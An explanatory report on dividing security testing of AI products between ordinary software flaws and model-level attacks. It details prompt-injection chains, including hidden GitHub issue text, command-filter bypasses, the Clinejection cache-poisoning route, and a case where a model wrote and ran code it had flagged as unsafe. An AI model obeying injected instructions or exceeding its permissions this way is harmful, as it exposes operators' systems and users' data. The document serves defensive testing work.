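# Dividing security testing of AI products between ordinary software flaws and attacks on the model

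## Ordinary software flaws, attacks on the model, and the tests that look for them

Security testing is the authorised search for ways to make a system leak data, act without permission or stop working, so that its owner can block them before an attacker uses them. An AI product is any software that contains an AI model, such as a customer-service chatbot, an assistant that summarises email or a coding tool. Most use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The rest of the product is conventional software and fails in the ways such software has for decades. The model can also fail in its own ways, because people can sometimes steer it through wording alone.

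### What an AI product consists of

A customer of an online shop might reach its support assistant through a web front end, the pages that run in her browser. She logs in to an account, which determines what she may see. Her question goes to the application code, the shop's own program, which combines it with the shop's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and any documents that might help, such as the returns policy or her earlier emails. Engineers call the fetching of those documents retrieval-augmented generation. The model reads the combined text and writes a continuation, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order, pay a refund or send an email. If it requests a tool, the code runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An assistant that chooses and carries out actions through tools in this loop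 is an agent. All of this runs on hosting, the servers and databases that the shop usually rents from a cloud company, and the shop usually rents the model too.

Many possible security flaws in an AI product have nothing to do with AI. A front end that displays text without cleaning it may run an attacker's script in another customer's browser. The account system may check that a customer is logged in but not that the order on the screen is theirs, a fault testers call broken access control. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated components, poor error handling and passwords in the source code among the usual problems in application code. The hosting may include a database that anyone on the internet can query.

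Other failures occur only because the product uses a model. The model may write things the shop forbids or reveal its system prompt to a customer. An attacker may have written some of the text in a document it retrieves. If the model has tools, bad output can lead to a harmful action, such as a refund to the wrong person, and the damage grows with the permissions the shop has given it. The security non-profit OWASP calls it "excessive agency" to give a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and ranks it third among the risks to LLM applications in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

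An ordinary flaw is a weakness in code, configuration or access control that would be a weakness even without an AI model. A model-level attack gets the model to produce output or take actions its operator did not intend. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the model with a human clerk who takes orders only from the operator. A database left open would still be exposed, but an instruction an attacker put in a document would have no effect because the clerk would ignore it.

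### How words steer a model

A prompt is the text a model receives. Prompt injection is text, or an image or sound, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types it in, and indirect when it is in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He can do this without access to the recruiter's system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that an indirect injection frequently harms the product's own user, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

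A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own content rules, for example to write instructions for making a drug. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, while NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, along with direct prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, wants the two kept apart. As quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he says injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. Willison's distinction is the useful one for dividing testing time, because a jailbroken chatbot says something its maker prohibited, while an injected one may use somebody else's permissions. A count of prompt injections under OWASP's definition includes both.

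Both work because of how a model processes text. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to old telephone exchanges, which received commands as tones on the same line that carried the voice, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could send the exchange commands. AT&T fixed this with a redesign that sent commands down a separate channel and became a standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands, an attacker types part of a command into a form, and careless code passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command, with gaps for the values, separately from the values, so the database cannot treat a value as a command.

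LLMs have no such fix. As David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains, a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. Nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. NIST compares the cause to that of SQL injection. David C accepts the comparison up to a point, but objects that it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix.

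Applications already wrap the developer's instructions, the user's words and retrieved documents in markers that assign each a role, and model makers train their models to give some roles priority. But the markers are also text, and the style of a passage can influence the model more than its markers do. Willison describes an experiment on role confusion, the researchers' term for a model treating text as belonging to a role because it looks like what usually appears there. When the researchers reworded attack text so that it no longer resembled the expected format, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would have found the two versions equivalent. Training, labels and filters do lower the odds of a successful attack, and David C recommends some of them, but he doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability.

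### Penetration tests and AI red teams

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system using the tools and techniques a real adversary might use. It ends in a report of findings. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares it to a financial audit, in which an outsider checks that the finance team's day-to-day tracking of money works. On that view, an annual test checks a company's own process for finding flaws and is not a substitute for it.

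The system's owner orders the test, sometimes because an outside rule requires it, such as the payment card industry's security standard, an example given in Jisc's *Penetration testing*. The British government's guidance for teams that build public services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, tells them to bring in outside testers before a service reaches public beta or handles real users' data, and to run cheaper tests of their own more often. *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, from the ministry MHCLG, asks for a test at least every twelve months and says teams must agree the date and scope with the ministry's security staff beforehand.

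Outside testers sell their time, so the buyer sets the scope and length of a test in advance, and the search stops when the time runs out, however many flaws remain. Jisc, whose members include British universities, advises owners to fix the obvious problems first so that they don't pay specialists to find them. Testing is also limited by consent, because under the British guidance a team needs explicit permission from any supplier whose software it wants to examine, and in an AI product suppliers tend to own both the model and the hosting.

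AI red teaming is authorised adversarial testing of an AI model or product for security failures, harmful output or both. Large developers have their own red teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who belong to Microsoft's, distinguish testing a model by itself from testing a system that connects the model to other software, and warn that an attack on the model alone may not work on the finished product. Some organisations use the term for something close to a penetration test, while others test only the generative features. A buyer who orders "AI red teaming" without specifying the scope could receive two weeks of attempts to make a chatbot produce hate speech and no testing of its refund tool.

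Software can do part of this testing. Mozilla.ai's blog post *What do you mean by AI testing...?* explains that a typical scanning tool generates attacks from a few sample questions, for instance by inserting odd characters, and sends them to the application. Fixed rules or a second model then judge the replies. The judging is the weak point. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they trust models' judgments less in specialised fields such as cybersecurity.

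In an assumed-breach test, testers assume that an attacker already controls the model and check what the surrounding system lets it do. This fits NIST's suggestion that developers design systems expecting a model to produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it. Much of the work is checking permissions, which is familiar to penetration testers.

### What a tester can prove

Penetration testers grade the findings in their reports by severity so that the owner knows what to repair first. Under the British guidance, testers should explain how serious each weakness is and how easily somebody could exploit it. The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System runs from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above are rated critical.

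Ordinary flaws suit this treatment. Suppose the shop's order page shows anybody's order to a customer who changes the number in the web address. The tester changes the number, sees a stranger's order and writes down the request. A developer repeats the request, gets the same result, repairs the code and repeats the request to confirm the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues call traditional vulnerabilities "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". They were comparing these vulnerabilities with harmful output, not prompt injection, but the contrast largely applies to prompt injection too, because the evidence for both comes from a model whose replies vary. Some ordinary flaws are harder to reproduce because they appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same instant.

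A model-level attack, by contrast, tends to succeed only some of the time, because most LLM products choose each token partly at random. If an injection works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a tester who makes fifty tries has about a 40% chance of seeing the attack work, while an attacker who emails the same text to a thousand assistants can expect ten successes. Even three hundred failures in a row rule out only success rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence, and only for that wording.

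The many ways to word an attack are a harder problem for testers than the randomness of the model's replies. Testers can make replies more repeatable by fixing the random seed and lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters. That helps them re-run an old attack after a repair, but it does nothing about attacks nobody has thought of. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article from the security-testing firm NVISO, opens with a team that had tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the secret instructions with a variation the tests had missed. NIST warns more generally that evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck can do. NVISO adds that the software around the model, such as login checks and request limits, remains as testable as ever.

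For the same reason, it is hard to grade the severity of an attack that works one time in a hundred. For products with tools, David C proposes rating the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. By that rule, an injection that works 1% of the time is a nuisance in a chatbot that can only produce text, but serious in an agent that pays refunds.

A finding is a weakness that a tester reports. An incident is a harmful or unauthorised event, and a breach is an incident in which an outsider gains access or data. A tester who shows that a planted email could make the assistant forward a customer's messages has a finding. It is an incident if the assistant wrongly cancels a hundred orders, and a breach if a stranger reads the messages. Writers on AI security often treat these as the same thing. One NVISO article cites both a 540% rise during 2025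 in valid prompt-injection reports on platforms that pay outsiders to report flaws, and an IBM figure that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The reports are findings, and their number can rise simply because more people are looking. The IBM figure covers organisations that had already suffered a breach, and it does not show how the intruder got in.

Counts of incidents and breaches depend on detection probability, the chance that somebody notices an attack, classifies it correctly and records it. A crashed server is easy to notice, but an injection often looks like legitimate input, as NVISO notes, and may leave no trace except an ordinary-looking email in the sent folder.

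### Why the division matters

A tester who spends a day trying to talk the assistant into paying a refund has one less day to check whether customers can read each other's orders. Automated scans save a little time, but a person still has to read the results and decide which are real. The product's owner would like to know how much one more day of each kind of testing would reduce expected loss, which depends on how often attackers use each route and how much they take when they do.

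People disagree about how to divide security testing time. Some say teams should fix ordinary flaws first. Others expect manipulation of the model to become the main threat as agents gain tools and autonomy. A third group holds that such attacks are already common and that most go unnoticed.

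## Attacks that combine both, and how they get counted

It would help to know what share of attacks on AI products go through the model, but many of the best-documented attacks start with text that misleads a model and then exploit an ordinary software flaw, such as a server with too much access. Whoever counts these attacks has to decide whether to classify them as attacks on the model or as attacks on ordinary software.

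### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that the team at IBM Research ran on proprietary products in 2025. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. Proprietary products usually go through stricter review, but the team found similar weaknesses in them.

The first product was a coding assistant for GitHub, the site where developers store code in repositories and report faults in posts called issues. When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant read the issue, its comments and a copy of the code, then posted a proposed fix. It could also draft the code change for a developer to approve. The testers took several roles, including that of a stranger who could view the code and open issues but could not change anything.

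The stranger got in through the text of an issue. GitHub's formatting can hide text from the page, so the developer who tagged the issue saw a harmless bug report while the model also received hidden instructions. When an issue described an error that did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct, so an attacker could invent an error and push the assistant towards a harmful "fix". The assistant still posted detailed feedback after a failed injection, and an attacker could practise in his own repository until the wording worked.

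The testers then set out to run code on the assistant's server. The assistant's developers had limited its terminal tool to an approved list of commands, drawn from those it used most often in benchmark tests, and had banned certain options. But some approved commands have little-known features that start other programs. An issue that told the assistant to use those features let the testers run whatever they liked.

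That code ran in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from its surroundings. But this container let the testers connect to their own server, and it had access to cloud storage that held copies of subscribed repositories. On a live service, those would include other customers' code. The testers worked on a pre-production copy. Being able to read the source code saved them time, but they think a determined outsider could have inferred much the same by watching how the assistant behaved.

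The second product was a platform where users could build their own chatbot agents from a library of tools. One tool ran Python code, and another let users write new tools in Python. The testers prompted the model for code that would give them remote control of the server. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

They could have bypassed the model and its safeguards, because the tool builder had a debug interface where users could run their own code. Behind the interface was another badly isolated container, which did not limit outbound connections and contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage also kept files from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another user's data.

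When the testers later asked the developers what they had been relying on, the GitHub assistant's team cited user approval, saying that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The user could not see the hidden instructions, so this consent gave little protection. The team also relied on a filter that matched commands against fixed patterns. Once a command matched the approved list, the filter skipped the banned list, so an attacker could attach a banned command to an approved one.

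The developers had also assumed that the existing cloud hosting was secure because it already ran other applications. The hosting's monitoring missed the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. The second platform had fewer safeguards because its developers saw it as a playground and expected users to add their own before putting an agent into production.

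The two tests show in detail how an attack can pass through several safeguards that each looked reasonable to the people who built them, but two tests by one team are not enough to establish how common these faults are.

### A chain at Microsoft

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a similar chain from Microsoft's own red-teaming. The testers first used prompt injections in a language for which models have little training text to learn the names of Python functions inside the product. They then planted instructions in content the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. When they executed the script, it sent out private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand and did not need the mathematical methods researchers use to search for attack text.

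The one-sentence account leaves out what permissions the script had. Still, the outcome implies that code the model wrote under the influence of an outsider's text could reach private data. The same team's attack through FFmpeg, an outdated video-processing component, did not involve the model.

### Clinejection

Penetration testers stop when they have proved their point. The case known as Clinejection went further, because somebody used the stolen access.

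Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an automatic job in which a model, Anthropic's Claude, read each new issue on Cline's GitHub page and responded to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the model could run commands. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the security researcher's own account of the flaw, explains how a stranger could get from there to Cline's published software:

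1. The job copied the title of the issue into the model's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title and have the model run his code.
2. The job itself had few permissions and could not publish anything. But it shared a cache, a store of saved files, with the job that built and published Cline's nightly test version. The attacker's code could push out the saved files and put doctored ones in their place.
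3. That night the release job would load the doctored files and run the attacker's code, this time with access to the credentials for publishing.
4. Those credentials also worked for the ordinary releases that users install.

Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach somebody. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), written for the company, reports that staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, so the exposed token stayed active. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens and did not list this one. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that he had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

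On 17 February, someone used the old token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer.

Who stole the token, and how, has to be inferred from the available evidence. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reports recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published, with a title modelled on test material that Khan had left in a public repository. On 27 January the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic through an ordinary software flaw, by hiding a command in the name of a code branch. Bargury thinks the person was a bug hunter and not a criminal. Cline's post-mortem describes the route through the issue title as something an attacker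 could do, but doesn't trace the theft of this token step by step. Khan called that route the most obvious one, and it is very probably how the token was stolen.

The harm was small. The altered version was available for about eight hours and, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline found no malicious code and no loss of user data. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells monitoring for this kind of attack, considers the incident more serious because OpenClaw can run commands and read files and, by his account, installs a service that keeps running in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact low and said that installing the package does not install or start the service.

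The incident could have been much worse. Khan notes that the same weakness exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which updates automatically for many users and which Cline had claimed had five million installs. Cline replaced those credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

### Three ways to count the same attacks

Two public databases recorded the Cline incident differently. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), in the open software vulnerability database OSV, attributes it to a compromised publishing token, rates it low severity and assigns no class of weakness. It doesn't mention prompt injection, so someone searching OSV for attacks on models would miss the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes prompt injection followed by cache poisoning. Neither record is wrong about what it covers, because OSV's entry concerns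 a bad package and the other concerns how an AI system failed.

A tally of attacks needs a rule for those that exploit both software flaws and the model, and there are at least three options. Counting by entry point labels an attack by the first flaw the attacker exploited. Counting by underlying weakness includes every weakness the attack relied on, so one attack can add several entries to both the software and model counts. Counting by single fix labels an attack by the kind of flaw addressed by the one repair that was available to the owner at the time and would have stopped the attack.

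The table applies the rules to the four attacks. For the second IBM test it takes the route through the debug interface.

| Attack | Entry point | Underlying weaknesses | Single fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, GitHub assistant | Model-level | 1 model-level (model follows hidden text); 2 ordinary (command filter, container) | Ordinary: cut the container off from other customers' files |
| IBM, agent platform | Ordinary | 2 ordinary (unrestricted code tool, container) | Ordinary: isolate the container |
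| Microsoft operation | Model-level | 1 model-level (model follows planted text); 1 ordinary (script can reach private data) | Ordinary: run scripts without that access |
| Clinejection | Model-level | 1 model-level (model follows issue title); 4 ordinary (command access in a job open to strangers, shared cache, nightly credentials valid for normal releases, token left active) | Ordinary: remove the model's command access |
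| **Model-level share** | **3 of 4** | **3 of 12** | **0 of 4** |

The model-level share of the same four attacks is three quarters, one quarter or zero, depending on how they are counted. Four attacks are far too few to estimate anything about attacks in general, and these were chosen because they are well described. But they show that a percentage means little unless its author explains the counting method.

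Some entries are judgement calls. The script's access to private data at Microsoft and the model's command access at Cline are both examples of excessive agency, but the table treats them as ordinary flaws because fixing them means changing permissions. Someone who thinks the model's involvement made those permissions dangerous would move both to the other category, and the middle figure would become five of twelve. Splitting the second IBM container's faults into three or four separate weaknesses would move the share in the opposite direction.

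The single-fix rule depends most on judgement because applying it means deciding which fixes work. A model that never obeyed a stranger's text would also have stopped three of the four attacks, but the table leaves that fix out because nobody could have bought or built such a model. If it counted, either a software fix or a model fix would have been enough to stop those three attacks, and the rule could not classify them.

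The count also changes if each route is counted separately. The IBM testers had a second route into the agent platform, in which the model wrote and ran the code, and a second attack on the GitHub assistant, in which a false error report steers it towards a bad patch. Including these makes six routes, five of which enter through the model. The second route into the agent platform shows a weakness of the entry-point rule, which would label it "model-level" even though a model that refused every unsafe request would have protected nothing while the debug interface was open.

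The single-fix rule is hard to apply to the bad patch, the only one of the six routes with no easy ordinary fix. A container doesn't help, because the harmful output is the proposed code itself. The owner could stop the assistant from reading strangers' issues, but that would make it much less useful on a public project. The other option is to trust developers to review every patch closely.

Researchers who count findings on a larger scale have had to make the same choices. *ACaM* (2026), a study that maps what agents can do to find ways of attacking them, counts every confirmed exploit path separately because "patching one can leave another open". By that count, indirect prompt injection is the largest family of findings, but the most severe families are running an attacker's code and exposing passwords or keys. Testers could therefore start with different problems depending on whether they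 rank the results by number or severity.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) counted security problems by underlying weakness. They collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about security problems in OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed, and matched each to one or more entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The 342 reports received 521 labels, about one and a half each, and one Reddit post about a self-hosted set-up received five. The labels cluster in access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution.

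The catalogue was designed for conventional software, so Akhond and colleagues coded the mechanisms specific to agents, such as indirect prompt injection, in a separate layer. A reader who looked only at the catalogue labels would probably conclude that OpenClaw's security problems are mostly ordinary software flaws. The labels are based on what people reported, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit each weakness.

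*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 prominent studies and incidents in which attackers or researchers manipulated a model. It divides such attacks into seven stages: getting text in front of the model, getting past its refusals, exploring the system, staying in it, taking remote orders, spreading, and doing the damage. By the paper's count, at least 21 of the 36 went through four or more stages, and none completed all seven. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, so the growing number of stages is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

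If attacks are counted by entry point, every attack in Brodt and colleagues' collection is model-level, because the collection includes only attacks that begin with a prompt and excludes conventional exploits against software that happens to include a model. But in two of the cases, against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, the prompt served only to get code running, and conventional malware then took over the machine. A security company called in afterwards might find the malware but not the prompt.

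### Which link to fix

An attack that needs several steps fails if the defender blocks any one of them. Blocking the steps that exploit ordinary software flaws seems better, because those flaws can be fixed more reliably. A tester can check whether a container has access to other customers' files, and once that access is removed, an attacker cannot get it back by changing the wording of a prompt.

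Brodt and colleagues point out that filters for injected instructions are easy to install and barely disturb the product, but need constant updating as attacks change. Stricter designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately require a rebuild and make the product less flexible. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like NIST, tell developers to expect bad output from a model that reads untrusted input, so what matters in practice is what that output can do. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) draws a similar lesson from Clinejection, that when a system reads untrusted content and may also act, the gap between reading and executing is "the whole problem".

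Cline's later changes follow this reasoning. Rizwan writes that giving a model command access while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. Cline removed the job, stopped using the shared cache wherever publishing credentials are involved, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build. Any future automation of this kind is to be read-only. The company did not try to make the model more resistant to misleading titles.

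A defender who breaks only one link in the attack depends on that break holding, and ordinary controls and repairs do not always hold. The command filter in the first IBM test, an ordinary control, had an approved list, a set of banned options and a block on redirecting output, but the testers still got past it. Cline made an ordinary repair when it replaced the npm token, and for eight days it mistakenly believed that the replacement had worked. Such repairs are dependable only once somebody has checked them. Cline now requires staff to test that an old credential has stopped working, instead of checking a dashboard as they did before.

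Some invented numbers give a rough idea of how much each link contributes. Suppose again that an injection works on 1% of tries. An attacker who can practise freely, as the GitHub assistant allowed, will almost certainly succeed eventually, so the model's resistance adds almost no protection against him. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the container behind the model is badly isolated, he has about a one-in-ten chance of getting out. A second barrier with the same odds, failing independently of the first, would cut that to about one in a hundred.

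The model's resistance helps more against an attacker who can't practise and sends one email to each of many companies, because it protects most of them. So fixing the model-level link still helps, but how much depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly.

An agent's safeguards may not fail independently. The GitHub assistant had user approval, a command filter and a container, and none of them stopped the testers. In each case, its developers had underestimated how much an outsider could control what the agent did. Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolation, permissions that depend on the task and the user, checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's own steps, which were sometimes missing. Brodt and colleagues also recommend defences at every stage. Adding layers helps less if they all rest on the same mistaken belief. A tester can check for this by extending the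 assumed-breach test to each safeguard in turn. On the GitHub assistant, that would have meant examining the container without first finding an injection that worked.

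## The argument for fixing ordinary flaws first

Many people who attack AI products for a living tell owners to fix ordinary flaws first. The first lesson in the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, is that prompt injection "gets all the attention, but traditional security failures are still top billing". Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team in 2018, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that "traditional security exploits still rule".

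In April 2026 an interviewer asked Van Tuyl, whose company SpecterOps sells attack testing, whether his testers mostly found new kinds of AI failure or old mistakes in a new form. "Mostly the second one," he answered. The companies he sees want value from AI quickly, so they connect it to everything and stop asking how much access each connection needs.

None of these people gives a count, and Microsoft's examples don't fit its slogan neatly. The BlueHat abstract gives two examples of traditional failures, credentials left in Copilot's source code and testers running code through a jailbreak, but the second starts with a model-level attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing for the same team in January 2025, say in the seventh of their eight lessons that LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. They ask red teams to look for both.

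The argument for putting ordinary flaws first has four premises, which its supporters tend to state separately:

1. Most documented breaches of AI products used ordinary flaws.
2. Attackers take the cheapest route.
3. Developers can repair an ordinary flaw and check the repair, while no known fix removes prompt injection.
4. Tightening access and permissions also limits what a manipulated model can do.

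The word "first" in the conclusion could mean that a team should look for ordinary flaws before it tests the model, or that it should spend most of its time on them.

### How intruders got in

In two well-documented cases, intruders took data from AI companies' customers. One involved Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams sold by Salesloft. Drift can connect to a customer's account at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records, using OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one service act inside another without a password. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that somebody used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August 2025. The thief did not need to manipulate the chat agent to do this, and then searched the data for passwords and keys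 to other systems. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The other case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two intrusions. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took billing information and secrets such as access keys. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, and through it reached more customer data. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Fireworks described unauthorised use of internal credentials, but does not explain how the intruders obtained them.

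The stolen data included people's conversations with the assistant in Notion, a workplace app. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the theft affected under 1% of workspaces. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that Fireworks kept some of Notion's data despite promising in its contract to keep none. A test of Notion's own model would not have revealed that Fireworks was keeping the data.

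Researchers have also found exposed data without knowing whether criminals had already accessed it. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz took minutes to find a database, owned by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, that anyone could query from a browser without logging in. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz only listed the tables and sampled their contents, and DeepSeek promptly closed the database.

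That summer Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours on McHire, a site where a chatbot called Olivia screens job applicants for McDonald's restaurants. As they recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they tried prompt injection, but it failed because Olivia seemed limited to preset replies. They then noticed a login link for staff of Paradox.ai, the company behind the chatbot, and got in with "123456" as both username and password. Once inside, they lowered the applicant number in a request and saw a stranger's details, the same fault as in the shop's order page described earlier.

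The often-repeated figure of 64 million records appears to come from the application numbers, since the researchers' test application was about number 64,185,742. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk* counts applications, and one person may have sent several. Paradox.ai called the oversight an isolated incident, though Krebs on Security (2025) reports that recent breaches involving its employees in Vietnam complicate that account.

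Two later exposures were larger by some measures. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a social network for AI agents whose database, in early 2026, exposed 35,000 email addresses and the access tokens of 1.5 million agents to any visitor. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an open storage folder at 302.ai, which resells access to many AI models. The folder contained over 144,000 chat logs, and the researchers who found it had no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them.

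Based on the published details, all six cases count as ordinary, whether classified by entry point, underlying weaknesses or the single fix. But only Drift and Fireworks are breaches. The other four are findings, which depend on where people choose to look. Wiz sells cloud security and is good at spotting open databases, which are also easy to prove with a screenshot. The documented record also includes the Cline theft, which very probably began with an injected issue title, and it omits many other injections if most go unnoticed.

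The Drift breach is weak evidence about AI products in particular, because the thief could have used any add-on that held the same Salesforce tokens. No one has done a census of breaches that would justify saying ordinary flaws cause most of them. The cases do support the claims that ordinary flaws have caused several of the largest known exposures at AI companies, and that an AI product inherits all the risks of business software.

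### What an attack costs and what it earns

Carroll and Curry's few hours on McHire are a small example of attackers taking the easiest route. The start-up CodeWall describes a larger one in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It claims that its autonomous hacking agent needed only a domain name and two hours to gain full read and write access to the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI assistant. The Stack reports that the attempt cost $20 in tokens. The agent found 22 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests) that required no login, one of which was open to SQL injection. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 46.5 million chat messages were within the agent's reach.

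Kiledjian (2026) considers the flaw credible but thinks the evidence doesn't fully support the claimed impact. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and The Decoder cites Kiledjian's objection that the company blurs the difference between having access to data and taking it. The $20 also excludes the cost of building the agent and of trying it on any companies where it found nothing. Still, if software can find a flaw like this in two hours, ordinary flaws are becoming cheaper for criminals to find, including flaws that nobody bothered to look for before.

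But prompt attacks are cheap too, and hiding an instruction in an email costs less than $20. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that simple methods often work as well as mathematical ones and that jailbreaking most models costs little. Siva Kumar's team searched 4chan, Reddit, Discord and other forums for the computer-generated attack strings that academics study. They found none, but hand-written jailbreaks were widespread.

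Thieves also care about the value of what they steal. Fireworks links its intruders to a group that resells stolen access to language models, and the thief in the Drift breach searched the exported records for Amazon keys. Such credentials are in databases and configuration files, which a typical chatbot can't open.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop has 100,000 customers and a thief wants their records. If he spends a day looking for ordinary flaws, he has a 30% chance of reaching the whole database, or 30,000 records on average. If he instead spends the day planting instructions in a thousand customers' emails, each has a 1% chance of working on the assistant that reads them. The assistant can open only the account of the customer it is serving, so he would get about ten customers' records, and he will choose to look for ordinary flaws.

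If the assistant can instead search every account, one successful injection exposes all 100,000 records, and an attacker who tries a thousand times will almost certainly succeed. The model is then the better route for an attacker, so the premise that attackers take the easiest route supports testing the model first.

Where ordinary flaws are the attacker's better route, they remain so only until somebody fixes them. If the shop cuts the thief's chance of finding a way into its database to one in ten thousand a day, both routes yield ten records on average, and further hardening will lead him to use the emails instead. The premise is therefore a good reason to start with ordinary flaws, but not to keep working on them indefinitely.

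### Repairs that a tester can check

Microsoft's January 2025 paper describes a repair that shows the advantage of working on ordinary flaws. The company's testers examined an AI video-processing product that used the outdated FFmpeg component mentioned earlier. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests for him, including to internal systems he cannot reach directly. An attacker only had to upload a specially made video file. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limits the harm from future flaws.

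Some repairs take only hours. The "123456" login stopped working less than two hours after Carroll and Curry reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had resolved the rest.

Moltbook's developers needed four fixes and finished the last one less than three hours after the report. The first fix stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit other people's posts. After the developers blocked editing, a Wiz researcher confirmed the repair by trying, and failing, to restore a post he had altered as a test. He then found more open tables. Each step had a clear result, although it took someone outside the company to keep testing.

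Testing for prompt injection gives less clear results because the model's replies vary. Van Tuyl therefore advises testers to log every input and output and record the conditions in which an attack worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like David C, expect defences to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

That difference concerns single flaws, though, and ordinary flaws keep appearing. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports on a scan by the German security firm Crissy Field of apps built with Lovable, an AI tool that writes web applications from plain-language descriptions. Of 34,545 projects that stored data with the service Supabase, which Moltbook also used, 24,664 (71%) returned records to a visitor who had not logged in. Some of those records, such as product lists, may be public on purpose, but 7,403 projects (21% of the total)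 exposed email addresses.

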